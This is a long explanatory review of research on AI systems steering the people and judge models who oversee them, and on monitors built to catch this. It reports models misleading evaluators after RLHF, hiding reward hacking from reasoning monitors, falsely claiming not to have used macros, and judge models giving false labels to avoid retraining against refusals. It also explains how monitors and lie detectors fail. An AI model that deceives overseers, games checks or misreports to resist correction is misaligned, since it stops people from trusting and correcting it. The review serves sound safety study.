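Registering a plan stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting a convenient one, as the cooperative's agent did. Here the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started, so the protection is incomplete. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, though it would matter more for a borderline result.

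### Changing minds that were already made up

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely volunteered why a competent person might choose the other option. Much of the agent's influence may therefore have come from speaking first on questions the analysts had not considered.

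That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also swayed people who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time. The 53-point effect in the table implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed. These percentages are probably based on a few dozen decisions, since the agent usually spoke first, but the difference is large.

A good argument can justify switching. But people moved towards whichever option the coin toss selected, and the merits of the two options cannot explain that, because they did not depend on the toss.

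### The recommendation was mostly settled earlier

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a weaker effect, and with only 50 people, the researchers could not rule out that it had none. By then, each analyst had an estimate to compare with the board's 3 to 4% threshold, which left the agent less room to argue.

But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. A further analysis used only the agent's leans on those choices, which had been set by coin flips, and no information about the analysts. It correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations to the board, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because it tested no prediction they had registered, so it needs repeating with new participants. The result does fit the way the task works, since an agent that influences how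 analysts measure a service has little need to push them at the end.

### Did the analysts fail to notice?

KIberblick's headline, which translates as "Experts follow the agent without noticing", has some support. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Afterwards, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that the agent's opinions were assigned.

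The evidence still doesn't fully support the headline. The analysts had read the agent's recommendations, so they must have known it was making them, and they later recalled most of their decisions accurately. They didn't guess that a coin flip had decided which side the agent argued, but they had no way to find out. Each analyst saw one agent making honest arguments for defensible options, as an agent with a sincere preference would. Their failure to guess the coin flip shows that the steering was well hidden, but it is little evidence of how alert they were. It remains unclear whether they knew how far the agent had moved them.

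If analysts don't mention the agent when justifying their answers, that is weak evidence that they didn't know they were following it. A statistician who learns an argument from a colleague or a textbook will usually give the argument when asked for reasons, without saying where it came from. Some analysts may also have preferred not to reveal how much help they had.

The 52% figure is also ambiguous. Almost half of the analysts did not rate the recommendation as more their own, which suggests that many recognised some influence. The question was also about the recommendation, where the agent's direct effect was weakest, while its largest effect was on how the estimate came about. An analyst who remembered comparing an estimate with the board's threshold and drawing the obvious conclusion could reasonably call that conclusion their own.

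A more direct test would ask analysts, for each choice, whether they would have chosen differently if the agent had argued the opposite. If they said yes for about 72% of the choices, they would understand its influence fairly well as a group, whereas 10% would mean the headline was right.

Analysts who followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else, so a manager could not have identified the most deferential ones by asking how confident they were.

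Herdağdelen and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than the headline, which is that analysts let the agent settle most of the analysis, "whether they were persuaded or went along", and that the analysts' own accounts often did not reflect this. Even this is a problem for anyone who relies on those accounts. A board member reading the justifications would seldom see the agent mentioned, although its lean had settled most of the choices. Turner likewise concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

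### Good reasons to go along

The analysts also had good reason to trust the agent. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. Telling analysts to avoid the agent would therefore have protected their independence but led to many more errors.

The analysts could check the agent's code, and it was usually good. But good code is weak evidence that the agent was right about whether large farms should count for more than small ones, because that depended on what the cooperative cared about. The good code may have made the analysts more relaxed about the weighting, which they couldn't check.

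Following the agent may be a sensible way for one analyst with no strong view to save time, but it becomes more serious when many people do it. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams that each consulted it might reach the same recommendation and take their agreement as confirmation, even though they had all used the same adviser. The trial could measure the agent's influence because coin flips decided which side it was assigned. In ordinary use, the agent would push teams the same way almost every time, so comparing their recommendations would not reveal its influence.

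The 86% figure may overstate how much an ordinary agent sways people, because the researchers told this agent to argue for one side. They also used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years or less of analysis experience. People working in a field they know well might have started with firmer opinions.

### Does expertise help?

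In the trial, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and distrust of AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But with only 50 people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from any of them.

A smaller study is more encouraging. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test from a major American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, though this meant finishing less.

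The two results are compatible because an invalid solution contains an error that an expert can find, whereas the choices in the Anthropic trial were all defensible. Expertise helps people recognise a bad method, but it may not help them realise that they would have defended a different good one. Estate agents had the same difficulty with listing prices. The experts' caution in the hiring test also left some work unfinished, so an employer who counts completed tasks would discourage such caution.

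The evidence from medicine is mixed and mostly concerns ordinary error. Requarth's article in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a very small group, but the result suggests that a mediocre tool can harm skilled people's performance the most.

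Doctors can also trust an AI too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses an experiment with a diagnostic tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists taking part. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they often overruled the tool when it was confident. In an experiment with 372 Danish family doctors, DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) found that an AI diagnosis of a urinary infection persuaded them less than an equally informative rapid test did.

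So experts don't simply defer to machines. The Danish doctors had a familiar test to compare with the AI, and the radiologists had their own reading of the scan. The analysts had no established answer to compare with the agent's advice, and many had not yet formed their own. None of these medical studies shows that experts can tell when an AI has influenced them. Discounting every AI diagnosis protects a doctor from bad ones, but it also means losing the benefit of those that are right.

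### Comparing yourself with your earlier self

An expert who works with an AI for months could try to detect its influence by judging the same thing again and checking whether their judgment has changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, offer evidence on how well that might work. In their study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, six of the ideas came from an AI system and the seventh was the same human-written idea, which the participants did not know would return.

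Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could have been chance. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the group's average would have had to shift by about 0.6 points for anyone to be confident that opinions had changed. Individual researchers were much less consistent, so one person's rating would have had to move by about 4.4 points.

An AI could therefore shift a scientist's standards by a point or two, and the scientist couldn't tell the shift from ordinary inconsistency, even with a perfect record of their earlier scores. Repeating many ratings would help, provided the scientist didn't remember the original ones. The study did not test whether participants noticed any change or isolate the effect of seeing AI-generated ideas, so it is evidence only about how hard it is to compare present scores with earlier ones.

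The inconsistency also matters to developers. Zhang and colleagues tuned their system to the first set of ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

### When training makes wrong answers convincing

Some people only grade what an AI has produced, unlike the analysts, who worked alongside an agent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether training models on human approval makes their wrong answers more convincing, by having people judge answers from before and after the training. The researchers knew which answers were correct, but the evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide for themselves.

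Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, so in the earlier formula for average reward, *q* rose while *c* did not. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 points for programming problems.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests. Evaluators who tested a faulty program and saw it pass became more convinced that it was correct.

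Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more of these errors, and the sizes of the increases are specific to the models and tasks tested. But unlike the people in most advice experiments, these evaluators knew their job was to find wrong answers, and they still accepted more of them from the models after training.

One way to help evaluators is to give them an AI assistant. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgments about whether AI outputs contained factual errors, bias or unsafe actions. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, and those with an AI assistant were right 61.7% or 64.5% of the time, depending on which of two assistants they used.

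Those averages combine a loss and a gain that roughly cancelled out. When the AI was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7% of the mistakes, but people with AI help caught only 20.6%. When it was right, the assisted group did better. The assistants seem to have made people more trusting without making them much better at telling good outputs from bad. A company that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the assistants were harmless, even if they caused people to miss the most serious mistakes.

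### An earlier success that may have been deference

Experiments on scalable oversight once looked more promising. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an AI model answered difficult questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. This suggested that people could use a model's knowledge while filtering out its errors. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined the transcripts to find out how the participants had achieved this.

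On a test of factual knowledge, people tended to do worse when they questioned the model longer. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

That strategy can outscore both the person and the model working alone, even without any oversight. For example, on 100 questions with four options each, a person might know the answers to 40 and guess the other 60, getting 15 of those right, for a total of 55. The model gets 70% right on both kinds of question. If the person answers the 40 they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, together they get 40 + 42 = 82. The person has still accepted all 18 of the model's wrong answers to those 60 questions. Once the model also knows everything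 the person knows, the strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

The transcripts don't prove that people behaved this way. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern even if the questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern in a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. Few could have known those answers already, so the strategy would have been little use and does not explain any benefit they got from working with the model.

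### More research, more confidence

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In a preliminary one, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people using it were right 69% of the time. They would have done better by accepting every answer, so they must have rejected correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

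Another group also saw the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Seeing both arguments may have kept them from doing worse than the model, but it did not help them find the model's errors.

People had better conditions in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each worked through 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read a detailed answer from GPT-4 and then looked for evidence online. Half of them also received research questions written by GPT-4. Good answers to these research questions would, in principle, show whether GPT-4's argument was accurate.

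The research questions did not improve results overall. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about four correct answers out of 48, so it may have missed a smaller one. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers, including wrong ones, after doing their research.

Some trust in the model was reasonable, because it was right more often than not. But if people weigh new evidence well, research should on average make them less confident in a wrong answer, even one from a usually reliable source. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has just read a fluent explanation of a point of contract law is likely to search for the terms it used and will find pages that confirm most of it, while the error may be a single exception that the explanation left out.

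The models in these experiments date from 2023, and they made ordinary errors without trying to hide anything. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, and that their results are little evidence about more elaborate ones, such as multi-round debate. The freelancers had weeks instead of minutes and could consult sources the model did not control, although in half the cases the model had suggested what to look up.

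## Can an AI overseer tell when it is being steered?

People who check an AI's work run short of time, and doing their own research can leave them more confident in a wrong answer. Developers therefore give much of the checking to judge models, which are faster and cheaper. Judge models are also easier to study than people, because researchers can run one twice on the same case with a single detail changed and see whether the verdict changes.

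### What a judge model sees

A judge model is usually an ordinary language model prompted with a task, one or more answers, and the standard to apply. It gives a score, a label or a preference, often after some reasoning. Developers use these verdicts to train models and to decide which records a person should read.

A judge may have up to four kinds of evidence:

- the output, such as a final report
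- the actions, meaning the commands the system ran and their results
- the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, also called the chain of thought
- the internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, that the model computes as it processes text

A judge that had only the final report would have been in no better position than the cooperative's reviewer. Evidence helps only if it reaches the judge, and *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), by the evaluation group METR, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents.

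### Swayed by irrelevant details

The Elo model of oversight concerns weaker models trying to catch stronger ones. Tests of judge bias measure something simpler, whether a verdict changes when only an irrelevant detail does. In an example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the right answer is a plain statement that nothing happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The wrong answer is that the phone dies, with a 2021 paper as the supposed source. A judge that prefers the wrong answer may have given too much weight to the citation.

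Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve tests of this kind on fifteen judges. Seven were language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The other eight were *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so they also sent every original prompt twice. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when a cue is added and 4% when the prompt is simply repeated, the cue accounts for 8 percentage points.

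Swapping the order of the answers hardly affected the 2026 language models, but it made all eight typed decision models change verdicts. Several also favoured answers said to be preferred by most people or written by a famous model. Every typed decision model showed bias in at least three tests. Tone had the largest effect. A typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone, such as anger or cheerfulness.

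Both answers in the tone test were correct, and the "better" one was only clearer, so that fall is less alarming than it looks. A judge that marks down a clear but angry answer isn't approving a false one. Still, a system trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to adopt the tone the judge favors. Lukassen and colleagues also found that most cues mainly flipped verdicts that the decision model was already unsure of, so sending close calls to a person would catch some of the flipped verdicts.

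More capable judges are less susceptible to bias, but they are not immune. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the smallest judge changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 12% to 15% for the strongest. That comparison covers eight judges on one dataset. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model when Anthropic released it in 2025, remained highly susceptible to several biases.

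### Why a panel of judges may not help

If one judge is unreliable, a developer might ask several and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested predictions against real panels of similar judges. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for shared errors were off by less than one.

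Different kinds of judges can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 of the most confident mistakes of a typed decision model called Jev and gave the same cases to language-model judges. The judges repeated Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, in which case the judges were right. Across all of Jev's errors, the overlap was smaller but still well above chance.

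Agreement among a panel's judges may therefore mean as little as agreement among the CIA's sources in Cuba.

### Judges that can check for themselves

Some judges have tools to run the code, query the database and open the files that an agent changed, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools protect judges from a misleading note.

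Four judge models decided whether agents had completed tasks such as moving a database or fixing software. The judges each assessed every case three times without a note and three times with one. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. Software checks had separately established the right answer.

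The note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts it had previously got right. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still failed the agent. Even when the note's author said they had "only skimmed this", the judge reversed about 10% of its correct verdicts.

In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, wrote down the right conclusion, and then deferred to the supposed expert. Another AI model sorted the reversals into types, so these shares are approximate. The Claude judges also reversed themselves more often when they investigated for longer. That doesn't prove that investigating made them more gullible, because difficult cases probably caused both the longer investigations and the doubt.

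The judge had just counted the rows, so it should have given the expert's unsupported opinion little weight against that count. Some deference was reasonable, because a real expert's verdict is evidence and the judge had no way to learn that this expert did not exist.

It is less clear how far an agent could exploit this. The note worked best in the judge's instructions, which an agent normally cannot edit, and about half as well in the middle of the agent's own record. A steering agent would want to plant false notes of success, but these overturned fewer correct verdicts than false notes of failure on four of the five sets of tasks. The exception was software repair, where many agents now work. Simple countermeasures reduced the harm, but they also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected them.

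### An honest answer for comparison

In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a second answer to compare with the first. Their method, JUSSA, makes the system answer the same question again while the researchers push it towards honesty by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. The term is unrelated to steering an overseer.

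In the first test, a small model commented on 300 poems. One version of the request asked for an objective answer, and the other included the sentence "I really like the poem", which tended to produce flattery. The researchers used a single example to calculate a vector that made the objective comment more likely even when the request included that sentence. The judge then scored comments for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

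The table shows how the judge scored the flattering comment compared with the objective one.

| What the judge saw | Flattery scored higher | Same score | Flattery scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comment at a time | 42.3% | 57.0% | 1.0% |
| Each comment beside a more honest version | 76.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
| Both original comments together | 88.7% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

A judge that saw one comment at a time usually failed by giving both comments the same score. It was much better at recognising flattery when it also saw what the model might have written instead. Estate agents who saw only a single listing price could not make this kind of counterfactual comparison.

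The table doesn't include a false-alarm rate. JUSSA also raised the scores of objective comments, though by less, so a developer who investigated every score above a fixed threshold would investigate more objective comments too. The researchers used small models and asked them to misbehave, and they say they still need to test manipulation that a model has learned on its own.

JUSSA also did well at detecting several kinds of manipulation in a second test of 520 questions, even though its vector came from one example about false credentials. But the method depends on the quality of that vector. With a poor one, the cooperative's agent might write a second report that leaves out the same fifteen analyses.

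### Inferring hostile intent from behaviour

A monitor could ignore what a system claims and look for suspicious patterns in what it does. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested this on records of a trivia game. In each of 25 teams, three people played 25 rounds with an AI assistant. The assistant helped them for the first ten rounds, which earned their trust, and worked against them for the last fifteen.

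The monitors saw which answers the players chose, how much the players trusted each teammate, and what the people wrote to one another, but not the trivia questions. Their evidence therefore included more than actions. The paper is inconsistent about whether the monitors saw the correct answers. If they did, the task was much easier, because they could count how often the assistant was wrong.

When given ten rounds at a time, half of them from the hostile phase, the two best models classified about 81% and 82% of the samples correctly. GPT-4o scored 51%, no better than guessing. When given one round, every model without special training called every assistant helpful, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate were both zero.

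After training on 50 single-round examples, one small model flagged every hostile round, but also 17.8% of the helpful ones. The researchers reduced false accusations by waiting for several flagged rounds, and accuracy peaked at about 78% when they required three. Even so, if false alarms occurred independently, an honest assistant would be flagged three or more times in ten rounds about 26% of the time.

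The assistant in these games had learned to fool people, not monitors. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent that optimised against the monitor could appear cooperative.

### A lie detector that reads activations

A system may find it harder to disguise its activations than its words. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used them to decide which answers deserve expensive checking, with a method called SOLiD:

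1. Researchers train a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the activations behind truthful answers from those behind deceptive ones.
2. The classifier scores each answer that people or models are about to rate for training.
3. Suspicious answers go to a costly, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one who is easier to fool.
4. The developer trains the model on the combined ratings.

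The team tested models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. With the classifier set to catch 99% of deceptive answers, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Larger models seem to represent truthful and deceptive answers more distinctly, which makes the two kinds of answer easier to separate.

The 99% detection rate applies to the answers used for training, whereas the 14% is the share of deceptive answers that escaped detection after training. Training gave the model an incentive to produce the few kinds of lie that the classifier missed, because the cheap labeller might still reward them. A detection rate measured before training can therefore greatly overstate how much of the trained model's deception will be detected.

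False alarms were rare when the classifier was used on the same kind of data it was trained on, but they rose sharply when it was used on a different dataset. The table uses the researchers' false-alarm rates at a 90% detection rate. The figures in its last column are based on the assumption that one answer in twenty is deceptive.

| Model | Classifier's training data | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
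|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Same kind | 0.3% | 94% |
| Llama 70B | Different, worst result | 14% | 25% |
| Qwen 32B | Same kind | 1.9% | 71% |
| Qwen 32B | Different, worst result | 67% | 7% |

At 67%, the trusted labeller would have to check most of the answers, which defeats the purpose of the method. This problem is likely in practice because a developer often has no labelled lies from the new task. In another test, a classifier trained on text from other models flagged more than half of a small model's own truthful answers.

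Every lie in the main dataset was also recognisable from the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a model reading the text would have beaten their classifier on that dataset, so it is unclear how well the method finds lies that can't be recognised from the text. A lie detector may also find nothing in a report like the cooperative's, where every statement was true.

### What happens when training targets the evidence

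SOLiD uses its classifier only when people or models label the data. If the classifier's score were part of the reward, a model could increase its reward either by lying less or by changing its activations so that its lies looked honest to the classifier. The same problem affects any evidence that a developer uses in training.

In October 2026, Google described an accidental example in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During a training run, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts) unintentionally affected the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the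 hacking-related terms would have thought that the problem was disappearing.

For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. If the total rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The number of silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, although this estimate combines two measures that may not match exactly.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google could measure the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention only because it could also check the solutions themselves.

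Not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning helps preserve that evidence, but doesn't guarantee that it is complete. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) offer another way to learn what a model has left out of its reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns an activation into a short description. The other sees only that description and tries to reconstruct the activation. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

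‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between them. The idea is that a description must contain real information about the activation if the second copy can rebuild it.

In one case, developers told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, which are shortcuts in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to the program declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention this, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

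One experiment suggests that the NLA's descriptions can reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, although its instructions revealed that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the change back into activations, and added it to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

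The NLA also found signs that models suspected they were being tested but didn't mention it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these signs in 26% of problems from a well-known coding test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The difference is more informative than either figure, because nobody can directly check what a model believes. On a test about blackmail, the NLA found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 short pieces of each response.

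NLAs make many mistakes. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of their claims about a text's theme were correct, but only about a quarter of their claims about names or details were. An NLA might correctly identify a text about Korean history and then invent a king. Researchers can catch that error by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about a motive that way. Claims that recur at several points in a text are more likely to be true, so researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means.

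Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true either. The two copies train together, so the second could learn to extract useful information from a false description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing and translating the descriptions. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but not against false statements.

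In an auditing exercise, an AI investigated a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. Without access to the model's training data, it identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools. An NLA produces hundreds of words or word fragments to describe each activation, so Anthropic considers that it requires too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training. It is better suited to giving investigators leads than to judging every answer. Its descriptions would presumably also become less useful as evidence if developers rewarded models for producing innocent ones.

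### When the judge skews the label

James Smith gave the FBI misleading reports about Katrina Leung because accurate ones would have exposed him. A judge model can also steer the people who rely on it by letting the consequences of a report affect its content.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction. Some instructions involved mass surveillance, and others involved experiments meant to distress AI models. The judge only had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

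The researchers told the judge that Anthropic would use records with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its responses. The rate changed when the researchers altered the instructions but not the records.

| Instructions to Mythos Preview | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" records will discourage refusals | 85.6% |
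| No stated consequence | 27.8% |
| "Compliant" records will serve as the bad examples instead | 16.7% |
| Original consequence, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% |
| Original consequence, with an option to decline | 4.4% |

Some wrong labels came from a vague definition, since a judge could argue that a model complied with its developer's rules by refusing. The vagueness cannot explain the difference between 85.6% and 16.7%, because the definition was the same in both cases. Several judges also wrote in their reasoning that the true label would train away behaviour they considered right.

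The improvements in the last two rows did not produce many correct labels. With the stricter definition, Mythos Preview failed to give a usable label in 75.6% of responses, mostly because it refused. With the original definition and the option to decline, none of the Claude judges gave the correct label. Openly declining is much safer than giving a false label, because the developer knows that something is missing. Sonnet 4.6 gave false labels in 26.7% of responses even when it could decline.

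Judges from other companies gave wrong labels in about 1% to 14% of responses in the original test. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy in general, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to defend and did not search as hard for subjects that might sway the others.

The effect also appeared in longer tasks. The researchers asked AI auditors to test another model, write a report and add a label. When the label "non-compliant" would lead to retraining against refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in seven. When the consequence was reversed, neither gave a wrong label. In one Opus run, the report accurately described how the tested model had refused, but the label was "compliant". A person who read the report could have noticed the contradiction, but a training system that collected only the label could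 not have detected it.

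## What has been noticed in systems already in use?

In the experiments, researchers knew which books the chatbot was promoting and which answers were wrong. Nobody has that information about a system in ordinary use, so steering becomes known only if somebody notices and reports it.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

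OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before its release said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the update because users had responded well.

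By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with users also relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it.

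The testers' unease was justified this time, but OpenAI does not report how often such impressions are false alarms. The company has since said that it will block launches on such evidence even when user ratings look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

### False beliefs and thumbs-up ratings

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. AI models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy, and flagged those with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort someone's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. The researchers then looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

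About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Signs of an actual distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, which would be about 720 conversations in the sample, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%, or about 270. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often, users asked it to confirm a suspicion, or a grand idea about themselves, and it did.

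Most people who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, even after some had ended relationships or lost money. Those who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". But regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify a distorted action, so someone who sent an equally unsuitable message and never regretted it would not have been counted. These findings therefore don't show that people notice bad actions more easily than false beliefs.

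The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user had adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or moral judgments were rated well below average. A company that relied on low ratings to detect distortion would therefore tend to find users who had regrets and miss those who were still deceived.

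Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual distortion are probably too low, since people may regret following advice without returning to tell the chatbot. The counts could also be too high. The AI's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but wrongly flagging just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would produce about as many cases of distorted belief as the study found.

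The study also can't show what users would have believed without Claude. Its first filter removed purely technical conversations, so it would probably have excluded the cooperative's agent.

### Persuaded by somebody who didn't exist

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). This was a planned experiment, but it took place on a live forum whose members had not agreed to take part. The researchers said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

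The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", about one for every 13 comments. Posters award a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. The people who awarded them had noticed that a comment influenced them and said so publicly, but they didn't know that a machine had written it or that the experience it described was invented. Baumgarten, the Austrian official, similarly knew that he was spying but not for whom.

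The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told users on 26 April, at least five months after the first comments.

Reddit had caught some of the accounts itself. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34, or 62%, though the order of events is unclear. The total is known, which is rare, because the researchers disclosed their accounts. There is no figure for how many genuine accounts the same checks would remove. Recognising a fake account is also easier than recognising an AI's influence on a debate, and Reddit said it had not known the experiment was happening, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

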